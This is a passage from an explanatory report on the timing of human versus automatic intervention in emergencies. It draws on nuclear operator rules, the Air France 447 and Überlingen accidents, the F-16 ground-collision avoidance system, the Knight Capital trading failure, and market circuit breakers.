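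How soon operators can be relied on depends heavily on what counts as a manipulation and how long diagnosis takes. In 2008 the nuclear industry proposed a more lenient reading of the standard for accidents that coincide with a failure of digital controls. Opening two valves and starting a pump from one touch screen would count as one manipulation instead of three. With at least two clear alarms and suitable training, diagnosis would take no longer than a manipulation. If all six controls in the example were on one screen, the operator's finishing time would fall from 17 minutes to 3. The NRC (2008) objected that instant diagnosis was unrealistic because such an accident would set off a cascade of alarms. Its reviewers also asked whether several of the industry's times were measured from the event or from the first indication.

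The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also had doubts about the standard. In 1995 it advised against settling the question of automation this way because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. Five years later the committee still wanted to see a proper evaluation.

### What American regulators accept now

The NRC never adopted a general 30-minute rule. *Item B-17*, the NRC's record of the question raised in 1978, includes a rough calculation from 1982. It assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. Automating more of the actions would have cost an estimated $72 million across 143 plants, but the comparison of costs and benefits was uncertain by a factor of 10 to 100 either way. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements,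 judging that better training, plant-specific simulators and new emergency procedures had dealt with the problem. The new procedures are based on symptoms, such as pressure and temperature, so a crew can respond before identifying the fault.

The NRC (2016) requires a plant's owner to show that, for any action a safety analysis relies on, the time available exceeds the time required, with a margin for uncertainty (*Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions*). One acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single credible error. Suppose operators have 40 minutes, the task takes 15, and recovering from the worst single error takes 8. The total of 23 minutes fits, but the NRC would still examine the case more closely because the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes.

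The owner then has to test the estimate with real crews in a simulator of the plant. In this example, the crews would have to average 15 minutes or less, and each crew would have to finish in under 32 minutes, so that its time plus the 8-minute margin stayed below 40. If the crews can't do it, the owner has to change the design and should consider automating the action. The owner also has to keep checking that operators still have the ability.

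Simulator evidence helps only if it covers the difficult version of the event. In 1996 the owner of the Salem plant in New Jersey changed how operators switched the emergency cooling to a new source of water, and assumed they had 11.3 minutes to do it after a small leak. The NRC found the evidence inadequate because Salem's simulator could not reproduce the worst case, in which a valve failed to close automatically, and because the analysis left out credible operator errors.

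ANSI/ANS-58.8 remains in use. The NRC accepts the standard's way of breaking a task into parts but warns that its times came from tests with analog controls and may be wrong for digital ones. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the American Nuclear Society reaffirmed in 2024, also covers validating the times and keeping track of them.

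### The human cognitive reliability curve

A required time says nothing about how often a crew will exceed it. In 1984 Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic proposed the human cognitive reliability curve, which gives the chance that a crew has not responded correctly by time *t*:

*P*(*t*) = exp{ −[ (*t*/*T*½ − *γ*) / *η* ]^*β* }

*T*½ is the median response time, by which half of crews have responded. Analysts first adjust it for experience, stress and the quality of the controls. The constants depend on the kind of thinking the task requires. Skill-based tasks are drilled responses, rule-based tasks follow a procedure, and knowledge-based tasks require people to reason about an unfamiliar situation.

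With a median of 5 minutes, windows of 10 and 30 minutes are 2 and 6 times the median. For a rule-based task and the 10-minute window, (2 − 0.6)/0.601 is 2.33. Raising that to the power 0.9 gives 2.14, and exp(−2.14) is about 0.12. The table gives the other results.

| Type of task | *η* | *γ* | *β* | No correct response by 10 minutes | No correct response by 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
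| Skill-based | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8% | less than 1 in a billion |
| Rule-based | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 12% | 0.07% |
| Knowledge-based | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 19% | 0.9% |

The extra 20 minutes reduce the chance of failure by a factor of about 20 for a knowledge-based task and 160 for a rule-based one. The chance of failure also depends heavily on the median. If an analyst raises the median by 28 per cent to account for stress, as in a published example of the method, the rule-based chance of failure at 10 minutes rises from 12 to 22 per cent.

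Choosing the wrong type of task can distort the result even more. In the late 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute, the American power industry's research body, timed crews in plant simulators in its Operator Reliability Experiments and found that the three types of task did not predict how widely the crews' times would spread around the median. The institute kept the median but replaced the original curves with lognormal ones, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, and chose the spread according to the kind of signal the crew was responding to.

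Current NRC methods also use a lognormal curve. *InSight-R* (2025) and *NuHF Claw* (2026), which describe software for assessing control-room tasks, take a spread of 0.28 from NRC guidance. If the crew's median time is 5 minutes, this spread gives a 0.7 per cent chance that the crew needs more than 10 minutes and a chance of less than one in a billion that it needs more than 30.

Such tiny probabilities are not believable as estimates of failure, because they cover only slow crews, not crews that have misunderstood the fault. If the median time for closing the block valve at Three Mile Island had been 5 minutes (again an invented figure), the knowledge-based curve would have put the chance of its staying open for 142 minutes at about 3 in 100 million. The crew had decided early that the valve was shut, so extra time did not make them much more likely to close it. Analysts have to estimate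 the chance of such a misdiagnosis separately.

### Operators who see the fault early

A rule that does not rely on human action for the first 30 minutes might seem to hold back an operator who understands the fault after two. A crew that had learned not to touch the controls could watch a small leak become a large one.

ONR's guidance avoids this because it limits what designers may assume and leaves operators free to act. Operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically, and may step in at any time if it fails to work properly. They may even act early for commercial reasons, provided they do not undo what a working safety system is doing. For the first 30 minutes, the plant's design should prevent operators from turning off or reducing a safety system that is responding correctly to a continuing demand.

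The crew at Three Mile Island closed the block valve too late and damaged the core by cutting back injection too early. These principles would have let them close the valve in the first minute but barred them from cutting back injection while pressure was still low enough to require it.

Preventing operators from stopping a safety system has its own risk, because safety systems sometimes start by mistake. The industry paper on which the NRC commented in 2008 describes what can happen if emergency injection starts while a reactor is running normally. The pressurizer can fill until water escapes through its safety valves, and one of them may then stick open and cause a leak. Operators may have less than ten minutes to stop the pumps. Frederick thought he was preventing something similar. ONR's restriction applies only when the system is responding correctly, so the crew has to know whether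 it is. The guidance therefore calls for instruments that clearly confirm that the system is needed and that it has worked.

Operators can also decide when to stop injection by checking the plant's condition. In the industry paper's account of a burst steam generator tube, they first make sure that the reactor water is safely below its boiling point, that the plant can still remove heat and that they have replaced the lost water. At Three Mile Island the water was close to boiling when Frederick cut back the pumps, so by the first check he should have left them on.

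## Aircraft: Air France 447, Überlingen and automatic ground-collision avoidance

Nuclear regulators can ask for designs that need no operator action for half an hour, because automatic pumps can keep a reactor safe in the meantime. Pilots usually have minutes at most, and may have much less time in which they can still do something useful. On Air France flight 447, the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. At Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller gave an order 43 seconds before two aircraft collided. A system on the F-16 fighter is designed to wait until almost the last moment at which it can still prevent a crash.

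### Air France 447: the first 46 seconds

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots at the controls. The French investigators' *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) reconstructs what happened next from the flight recorders, which had spent 23 months on the seabed.

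An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked Flight 447's probes, and the measured speeds stopped agreeing. About a second later, at 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected and sounded an alarm, without the notice that automated cars usually give a driver before handing over. The automatic thrust control also disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode without the protection that normally keeps a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to keep up its lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

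The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, said almost at once that he had the controls. His response was excellent if measured only by takeover time. The aircraft was already rolling to the right, and he corrected it with large sideways movements of his control stick, at times from one stop to the other. He also pulled back, and within about ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees. A stall warning sounded briefly.

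The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute, and at that height it could climb so fast only by losing speed. As a rough calculation, if an aircraft is flying at 245 metres a second and its engines only balance the drag, a climb of 3,000 feet will slow it to about 205 metres a second.

Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds. He read out messages from the fault display. One pilot can't easily see what the other is doing with an Airbus sidestick, so he had to rely on the instruments to tell that the aircraft was climbing. He then asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose to about 6 degrees, but the aircraft kept climbing.

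The other copilot went back to looking for the fault. He switched his colleague's display to a different source of speed data just as the original source was about to recover, which kept the wrong speed on the screen for longer. His own display had been showing a valid speed again since about 30 seconds after the disconnection.

The stall warning started again at 46 seconds and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up. Neither man mentioned the warning. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

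### The captain's return

The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was at roughly 35,000 feet, close to where he had left it, but it was now falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. To diagnose the problem, he would have had to ask them what had happened and in what order, and there was hardly time. He had been away while the problem developed, and the copilots, who might have briefed him, did not understand it either.

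The stall warning had also just stopped, because the measured speed had dropped so low that the computers were rejecting the data that triggered it. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again. A pilot using the alarm to decide which way to move the stick would have been misled.

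BEA judged that by about 2:12 only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered the aircraft. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

The crew therefore acted both too early and too late, as the operators at Three Mile Island had. The pilot flying pulled the nose up before he knew what was wrong, and nobody pushed it down firmly while that would still have worked. He could have left the pitch alone for a short time, because even in the backup mode the controls hold the aircraft close to level flight without pitch input. Only the roll needed a moderate correction. The thrust was somewhat below what level flight required, so the aircraft would gradually have lost speed, but much more slowly than it did in the climb.

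### What surprise explains

The BEA treated surprise as a normal reaction that would have affected any crew. Little happens in cruise, so pilots concentrate less. This alarm came suddenly, at night, in cloud that the pilot flying was already worried about. The investigators thought startle and emotional shock, made worse by his lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude, could explain why his first control movements were so abrupt.

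They found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. He may have been absorbed by the roll or the fault messages. He had wanted to climb before the disconnection and may have carried on with that plan without quite deciding to. Later he seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, since he said he had the impression of speed and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The fault display had shown a maximum speed but no minimum. He may also have mistaken the shaking of the stall for a sign of excessive speed, because some training material linked shaking with both stalls and excessive speed.

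The recorders captured what the pilots said and how they moved the controls, so their thoughts have to be inferred. There is better evidence that other crews had been surprised too. Investigators studied earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost their speed indications in cruise, and almost all the crews that heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. None of the crews carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed. But those aircraft survived, so surprise alone cannot explain why Air France 447 climbed until it stalled.

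The design of the cockpit contributed too. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and this autopilot did, but the reason for the failure was not obvious. The flight-control computers had detected the sudden drop in several speed readings, using a check designed for blocked probes. Yet the fault display listed only the consequences, which were the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust and the change of control mode, and the messages replaced one another quickly. Both copilots recognized that something was wrong with the speeds, but neither called for the procedure that dealt with it.

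The flight director, a pair of bars on the main screen that show where to point the nose, may also have misled the pilot flying. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed and came back when the data seemed usable, which probably made them look trustworthy. By the time of the long stall warning, they were set to hold a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, so they indicated that the nose should go up. The procedure that nobody had started included switching them off.

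### Training for a failure that pilots expect

The copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in simulator sessions where they knew the warning was coming. The margin between the wing's normal angle and the stall is wide near the ground but very small at cruising altitude. The copilots had also done an exercise on unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, but in it the displays disagreed without any fault messages, so the real event looked quite different.

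BEA concluded that such sessions could not prepare pilots for startle, because trainees are more or less familiar with the failures they will face. The NRC's simulator tests of reactor crews have the same problem. A crew that knows a test is about to begin is already watching for something to go wrong, so its measured time is weak evidence of how it would respond in the middle of a quiet night.

Airbus, Air France and the authorities had relied too heavily on the written procedure for lost airspeed readings. They knew that the speed probes could ice up, and Air France had begun replacing the probes in the days before the accident. They considered the danger under control because the procedure existed and earlier crews had not strayed far from their flight paths, but they had not noticed that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure. BEA's 41 safety recommendations covered pilot training,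 simulators, cockpit displays and the way airlines learn from incidents.

### Überlingen: an order one minute late

A sensible order can do harm if it comes late. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo and two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed near Lake Constance, and a single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The German investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) gives the times, taken from radar and the recorders of both aircraft.

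The controller could have seen the conflict more than five minutes before the collision, when the Tupolev's crew first called him and reported their height. The aircraft were then 64 nautical miles apart. But he was working alone while his colleague rested, an unofficial arrangement that his managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen, so he had to move between two workstations and try to reach the airport on a faulty telephone system. The visual alert that should have warned him was out of service.

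To keep the required distance between the aircraft, the controller had to tell the Tupolev to descend at least 103 seconds before their paths crossed. He started to do so 43 seconds before they crossed. By then, both crews had received a first alert from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers.

### How the two aircraft coordinate

A TCAS unit interrogates nearby aircraft's transponders, the radios that report an aircraft's identity and height. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, direction and closing speed, and every second it recalculates the time left until the closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the pilots with a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain. When 35 seconds remain, if the two aircraft are still going to pass too close together, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb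 or descend.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one aircraft gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so it received "descend" and the Tupolev "climb", so that their paths would not cross.

The system allows each crew five seconds to react and expects a gentle change to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. An aircraft whose pilots begin five seconds after the advisory takes about three more seconds to reach that rate. In the roughly 27 seconds left before the closest approach, it brings its total vertical movement to roughly 700 feet. The two aircraft therefore pass about 1,400 feet apart if both crews comply, and about 700 feet apart if one complies and the other stays level.

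The table shows what happened instead.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 103 | Last moment for an order that would have kept the required separation |
| 50 | Traffic advisory in both aircraft |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | His message ends as resolution advisories sound: "climb" in the Tupolev, "descend" in the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order |
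| 22 | The Boeing's advisory strengthens to "increase descent" |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | The Tupolev's advisory strengthens to "increase climb" |

### Why the order defeated both systems

The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot and began to descend about two seconds after the advisory. In the Tupolev, the instructor in the right-hand seat had called for a descent before the controller finished speaking, and the pilot flying was pushing the control column forward when TCAS issued an advisory to climb. A third pilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order, which ended the discussion.

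Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The aircraft hit each other at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed several hundred feet below it. Because both descended at similar rates, the vertical distance between them hardly changed.

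The controller's order was too late to preserve the required separation, and it reached the crew just as the backup system was taking over. He could not have known this, because the units did not transmit their advisories to the ground. He depended on a radio report from the Boeing, whose crew could not make one until the frequency was free, 23 seconds after their advisory. By then he had turned back to the Airbus, believing that he had solved the problem. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision.

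The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was ahead and to their right, when it was to their left, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky. The crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but at night, with nothing to compare them against, they could not judge its height or path.

TCAS can reverse its instructions if a crew does the opposite of what it has advised. To prevent frequent reversals, the version on these aircraft did so only under certain conditions, one of which was that the aircraft that would be told to descend was already more than 100 feet below the other. These two descended less than 100 feet apart in height, so the condition was never met. The stronger advisories did not help either. When the Boeing's pilots obeyed "increase descent", they brought their aircraft closer to the Tupolev's height.

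Controllers in Karlsruhe had also recognized the danger. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the BFU thought they were right not to, because a broadcast would have broken the rules and confused everybody. Their restraint is defensible because, with half a minute left, another instruction is useful only if the person giving it knows what everyone else has been told.

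### Which instruction prevails

The Tupolev's crew had no single clear rule to follow. Their operations manual described keeping a lookout and obeying air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, with TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. International procedures allowed pilots to use their best judgement in a conflict, although guidance for European airlines already recommended following TCAS if a controller disagreed. The crew had studied the system but had never practised with it in a simulator.

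The BFU concluded that TCAS makes sense only if every crew in the world obeys it, so crews could have only one permissible response to a resolution advisory. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures accordingly. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, allowed an exception only for fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. A later version of the TCAS software was also better at reversing its advice when both aircraft move in the same direction.

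A controller may have information that TCAS lacks, such as why an aircraft is where it is and where it is going next. This is a fair objection to letting TCAS overrule the controller, and over several minutes the controller's wider view is usually more useful. It is less useful in the last 35 seconds. The Zurich controller took nearly eight seconds to speak his first order, and he was addressing only one of the two crews. The TCAS units recalculate every second and give both crews coordinated instructions. Following a different plan, even a clever one, is dangerous if the other crew does not know about it.

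Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the rule also bars the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the original clearance. This provision existed before the accident but could not have prevented it, because it applied only after a report and the controller never heard one.

### The F-16: waiting until a pilot would have acted

TCAS needs a pilot to carry out its instruction. Fighter pilots sometimes cannot respond at all. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain and leave a pilot unconscious for many seconds, unable to hear a warning. Other pilots fly into the ground because they are concentrating on a target or have lost their sense of which way is up. A warning may come too late for a disoriented pilot.

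Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It compares this escape path with a stored terrain map, allowing a margin for errors. It intervenes only when the path is about to touch the margin, then flies the escape and returns control to the pilot.

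The height this takes depends on the aircraft's speed and dive angle. At a constant speed *V* and a constant pull of *n* g, an aircraft diving at an angle *γ* loses this much height before it is level:

Δ*h* = (*V*²/*g*) ln[ (*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1) ]

An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second would lose 210 metres of height while pulling up at 5 g. If it first needed one second to roll upright, it would lose another 125 metres. With an assumed safety margin of 50 metres, the system would have to act at about 385 metres above level ground, some three seconds before impact. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it would have to act at just over 1,000 metres. A fixed minimum height that was safe for the steeper dive would therefore make the system act needlessly early in the shallower one.

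The engineers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions.

Avoiding ground collisions, the system's purpose, ranks last because fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground deliberately. A system that took control during an attack could ruin the mission or cause an accident. Pilots would also stop trusting it, and many would switch it off. The ranking means accepting that some crashes will still happen, for instance when the system's position data is too unreliable for it to act.

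An automatic recovery that the pilot did not need is called a nuisance, and it is the equivalent of a false alarm. To find out when a recovery would be a nuisance, test pilots dived towards terrain and pulled up at the latest moment they found comfortable. That gave the engineers an estimate of when an alert pilot acts, and they set the system to act after it. (Uber's developers were also worried about needless interventions when they made their test cars delay emergency braking.)

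Suppose that in the 30-degree dive, alert pilots pull up two seconds before the system must. They start at about 635 metres and the system at 385, so it never interrupts them. This gap exists only because the system pulls up as hard as a pilot would. If it pulled just 2.5 g, it would lose 545 metres in the pull-up and have to start at about 720, before many alert pilots had begun. The designers would then have to choose between a system that interrupts good pilots and one that starts too late to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

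Two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other as an automatic recovery approaches, so pilots can see it coming. They can also override the recovery. In 2016 the Air Force released a recording from a training flight over Arizona in which a student lost consciousness in a hard turn. His aircraft dived steeply while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, and Auto GCAS pulled it up.

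By 2019 the US Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven F-16s. The evidence is strong for cases like the student's, because an unconscious pilot would not have pulled up. The count is less certain for pilots who were awake, because some might have pulled up a moment later without help.

### What each timing assumes about the other party

When the Airbus autopilot disconnected, the design relied on the pilots to diagnose the fault quickly and set a suitable pitch and thrust. This made some sense, because pilots can fly safely for a while without a speed reading and the autopilot could not. But the autopilot handed over control whether or not the pilots were ready, and the system did not check whether the person taking over understood what had failed.

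The Zurich controller assumed that the Boeing would stay level, while the Boeing's TCAS instruction relied on the Tupolev climbing, or at least not descending. Both predictions were reasonable, but they could not both be right once the Tupolev's crew had chosen to obey the controller. The 2003 rule removes the need to guess, because each crew now knows what the other is required to do. It still depends on both crews responding correctly within five seconds, while surprised.

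Auto GCAS uses the pilot's behaviour as evidence. If an alert pilot would already have pulled up and this one has not, he probably won't. In the Electric Elves model, the wait cost stays close to zero until the last moment for a safe recovery, then jumps to the loss of the aircraft. The best time for the machine to take the decision back from the pilot is just before that jump, if it can calculate when that is.

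A delay in pulling up is good evidence that a pilot is unconscious or disoriented only while pilots keep flying as they would without the system. Pilots who came to rely on it might start to pull up a little later. The engineers would then have to measure the threshold again, with less room left between the pilot's recovery and the computer's.

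## Knight Capital: 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program

Auto GCAS can calculate the last safe moment to act and wait until then, but a faulty trading program has no such moment because the loss can grow for as long as it keeps trading. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American trading in listed shares, sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Senior staff saw something odd as soon as the market opened, but the program kept trading while Knight looked for the cause.

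The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the morning in detail in its 2013 order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### A release that missed one server

The program, called SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. Knight had written new code for it so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for retail investors, which started that day. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

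When Knight installed the new code in late July, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that the market had already filled. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 small customer orders.

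Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes, about twice as long as the faulty trading lasted, to fix the server and prevent the whole loss.

### Searching while the program traded

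Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. They knew something was wrong but could not tell what. The account collected positions from several sources, so its size did not show where the trades came from. The monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, raised no alarms, and did not show the limits, which the person watching had to remember.

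That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares that the program had sold without owning. If these positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they grew by almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have tripped within about a second.

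Knight had no procedure for such an incident. It left the problem mainly to its technology staff, who tried to find the fault while the system was still sending orders. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was reasonable, because problems that start just after a release usually come from the release. But the fault was in the old code, Power Peg, and removing the new code allowed more customer orders to set it off on those servers too.

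The same wrong guess would have done little harm if Knight had first disconnected SMARS from the market. People under pressure will probably guess wrong at least once, which is a strong reason to stop a faulty system before diagnosing it. The SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### What a stop at minute five might have saved

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping the program after 5 minutes would have limited it to about $51 million and saved about $409 million.

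The real saving could have been larger or smaller. The loss figure is what Knight finally lost on the shares it had accumulated, not a sum it lost minute by minute, and a stop at minute 5 would still have left it with perhaps $740 million of unwanted positions to unwind. But small positions are easier to unwind than large ones, and Knight's own trades were moving prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent. If the loss grew with the square of the time, as it would if every additional share worsened the price on all of them, Knight would have lost only about $6 million by minute 5. If half the loss came in a rush at the opening, the stop would have saved only $230 million. The SEC did not publish the loss by minute, or the time at which staff removed the good code.

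### When to stop first

Suppose staff think there is a probability *p* that a program is faulty. Letting it run costs *p* × *L* a minute on average, where *L* is the loss per minute from a real fault. Stopping it costs *c* a minute in lost business, so stopping is better when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

Knight's revenue in 2011 was about $1.4 billion, or about $14,000 for each minute the market was open. With *L* at $10.2 million, even shutting down the whole firm would have been worthwhile if there was about a 1 in 700 chance that a stop was needed. A needless stop costs more than the lost revenue, because customers' orders go unfilled, some customers take their business elsewhere, and the firm may be unable to trade out of risks it already holds. Even if the cost were 100 times higher, though, stopping would have been right at a probability of 1 in 7. Staff could not have known *L* in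 advance, although a position in the billions would have given them some idea.

The calculation depends on having a safe way to stop. At Three Mile Island, cutting back the pumps let the fuel overheat, so operators needed to understand the plant before they switched anything off. Disconnecting a trading program only stops it from adding to its positions. People who were late to stop AI agents in 2025 and 2026 could similarly have either halted the agent or investigated it while it ran.

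Someone still has to be willing to stop the program. A needless stop has a visible cost and an obvious person to blame, while the loss from waiting is uncertain at first. With a rule agreed beforehand, the technician doesn't have to justify the stop on the spot.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Two years before Knight's accident, an automatic pause at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading without anyone diagnosing the problem. In what became known as the flash crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down on the day, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators, traces much of the fall to the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large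 American companies.

At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts through a program that set its pace by trading volume, without regard to price. As buyers withdrew, fast trading firms passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes to 2:45:27.

The exchange's Stop Logic then paused trading for five seconds. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level, and each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If carrying out the waiting stop orders would push the price beyond a set range, Stop Logic halts trading to give other people time to place buy orders.

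During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-Mini soon began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but this is only one case, and buyers may have been about to return anyway. Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling after the E-Mini had started to recover. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

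The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and CME Group, the exchange's owner, objected to its emphasis on the investor's sale of 75,000 contracts. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) put the contracts at less than 9 per cent of the volume traded while the investor was selling. Waiting for an agreed explanation before stepping in would not have worked. CME Group also said that Stop Logic, its five-second trading pause, had worked as designed. As the operator it had an interest in saying so, but an advisory committee to the regulators agreed that the pause had worked well. *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, published by FOW, reports that committee members warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

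A five-second pause would not have helped Knight. The futures market recovered because the pause gave buyers time to return, whereas Power Peg would have resumed sending the same orders. A pause helps only if something changes before it ends, so a faulty program has to stay off until someone has repaired it.

### Limits, kill switches and market-wide halts

American brokers already had to limit their automated orders when Knight's program failed. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), usually called the market access rule, requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or resemblance to earlier orders suggests a mistake. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight paid a $12 million penalty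 in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight had controls at earlier stages, but none that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those going in. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

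A kill switch cancels a firm's unexecuted orders and blocks new ones, but it does not undo trades or close positions. Since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. The American rule does not mention a kill switch by name, though many exchanges offer one to their members. A pre-trade limit works even if nobody notices the fault. Someone has to decide to use a kill switch, but it can deal with faults that nobody thought to set a limit for.

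The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, describes the American circuit breakers, which stop trading across the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Individual shares have their own price bands and pauses, which the exchanges introduced after the flash crash.

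The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of halt | Index at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. The index closed below the level that had set off the halt on three of the four days, but a halt is meant to give people time to think, and they may reasonably decide that shares are worth less. The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, before most of the shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. That halt looks early, but the group advised against preventing halts just after the opening.

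### Whether an approaching halt draws trading forward

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, and their selling may trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market with and without a circuit breaker. In their model, prices swing more widely and trading surges as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Their market data supported these predictions, though they found that a circuit breaker could leave investors better or worse off overall.

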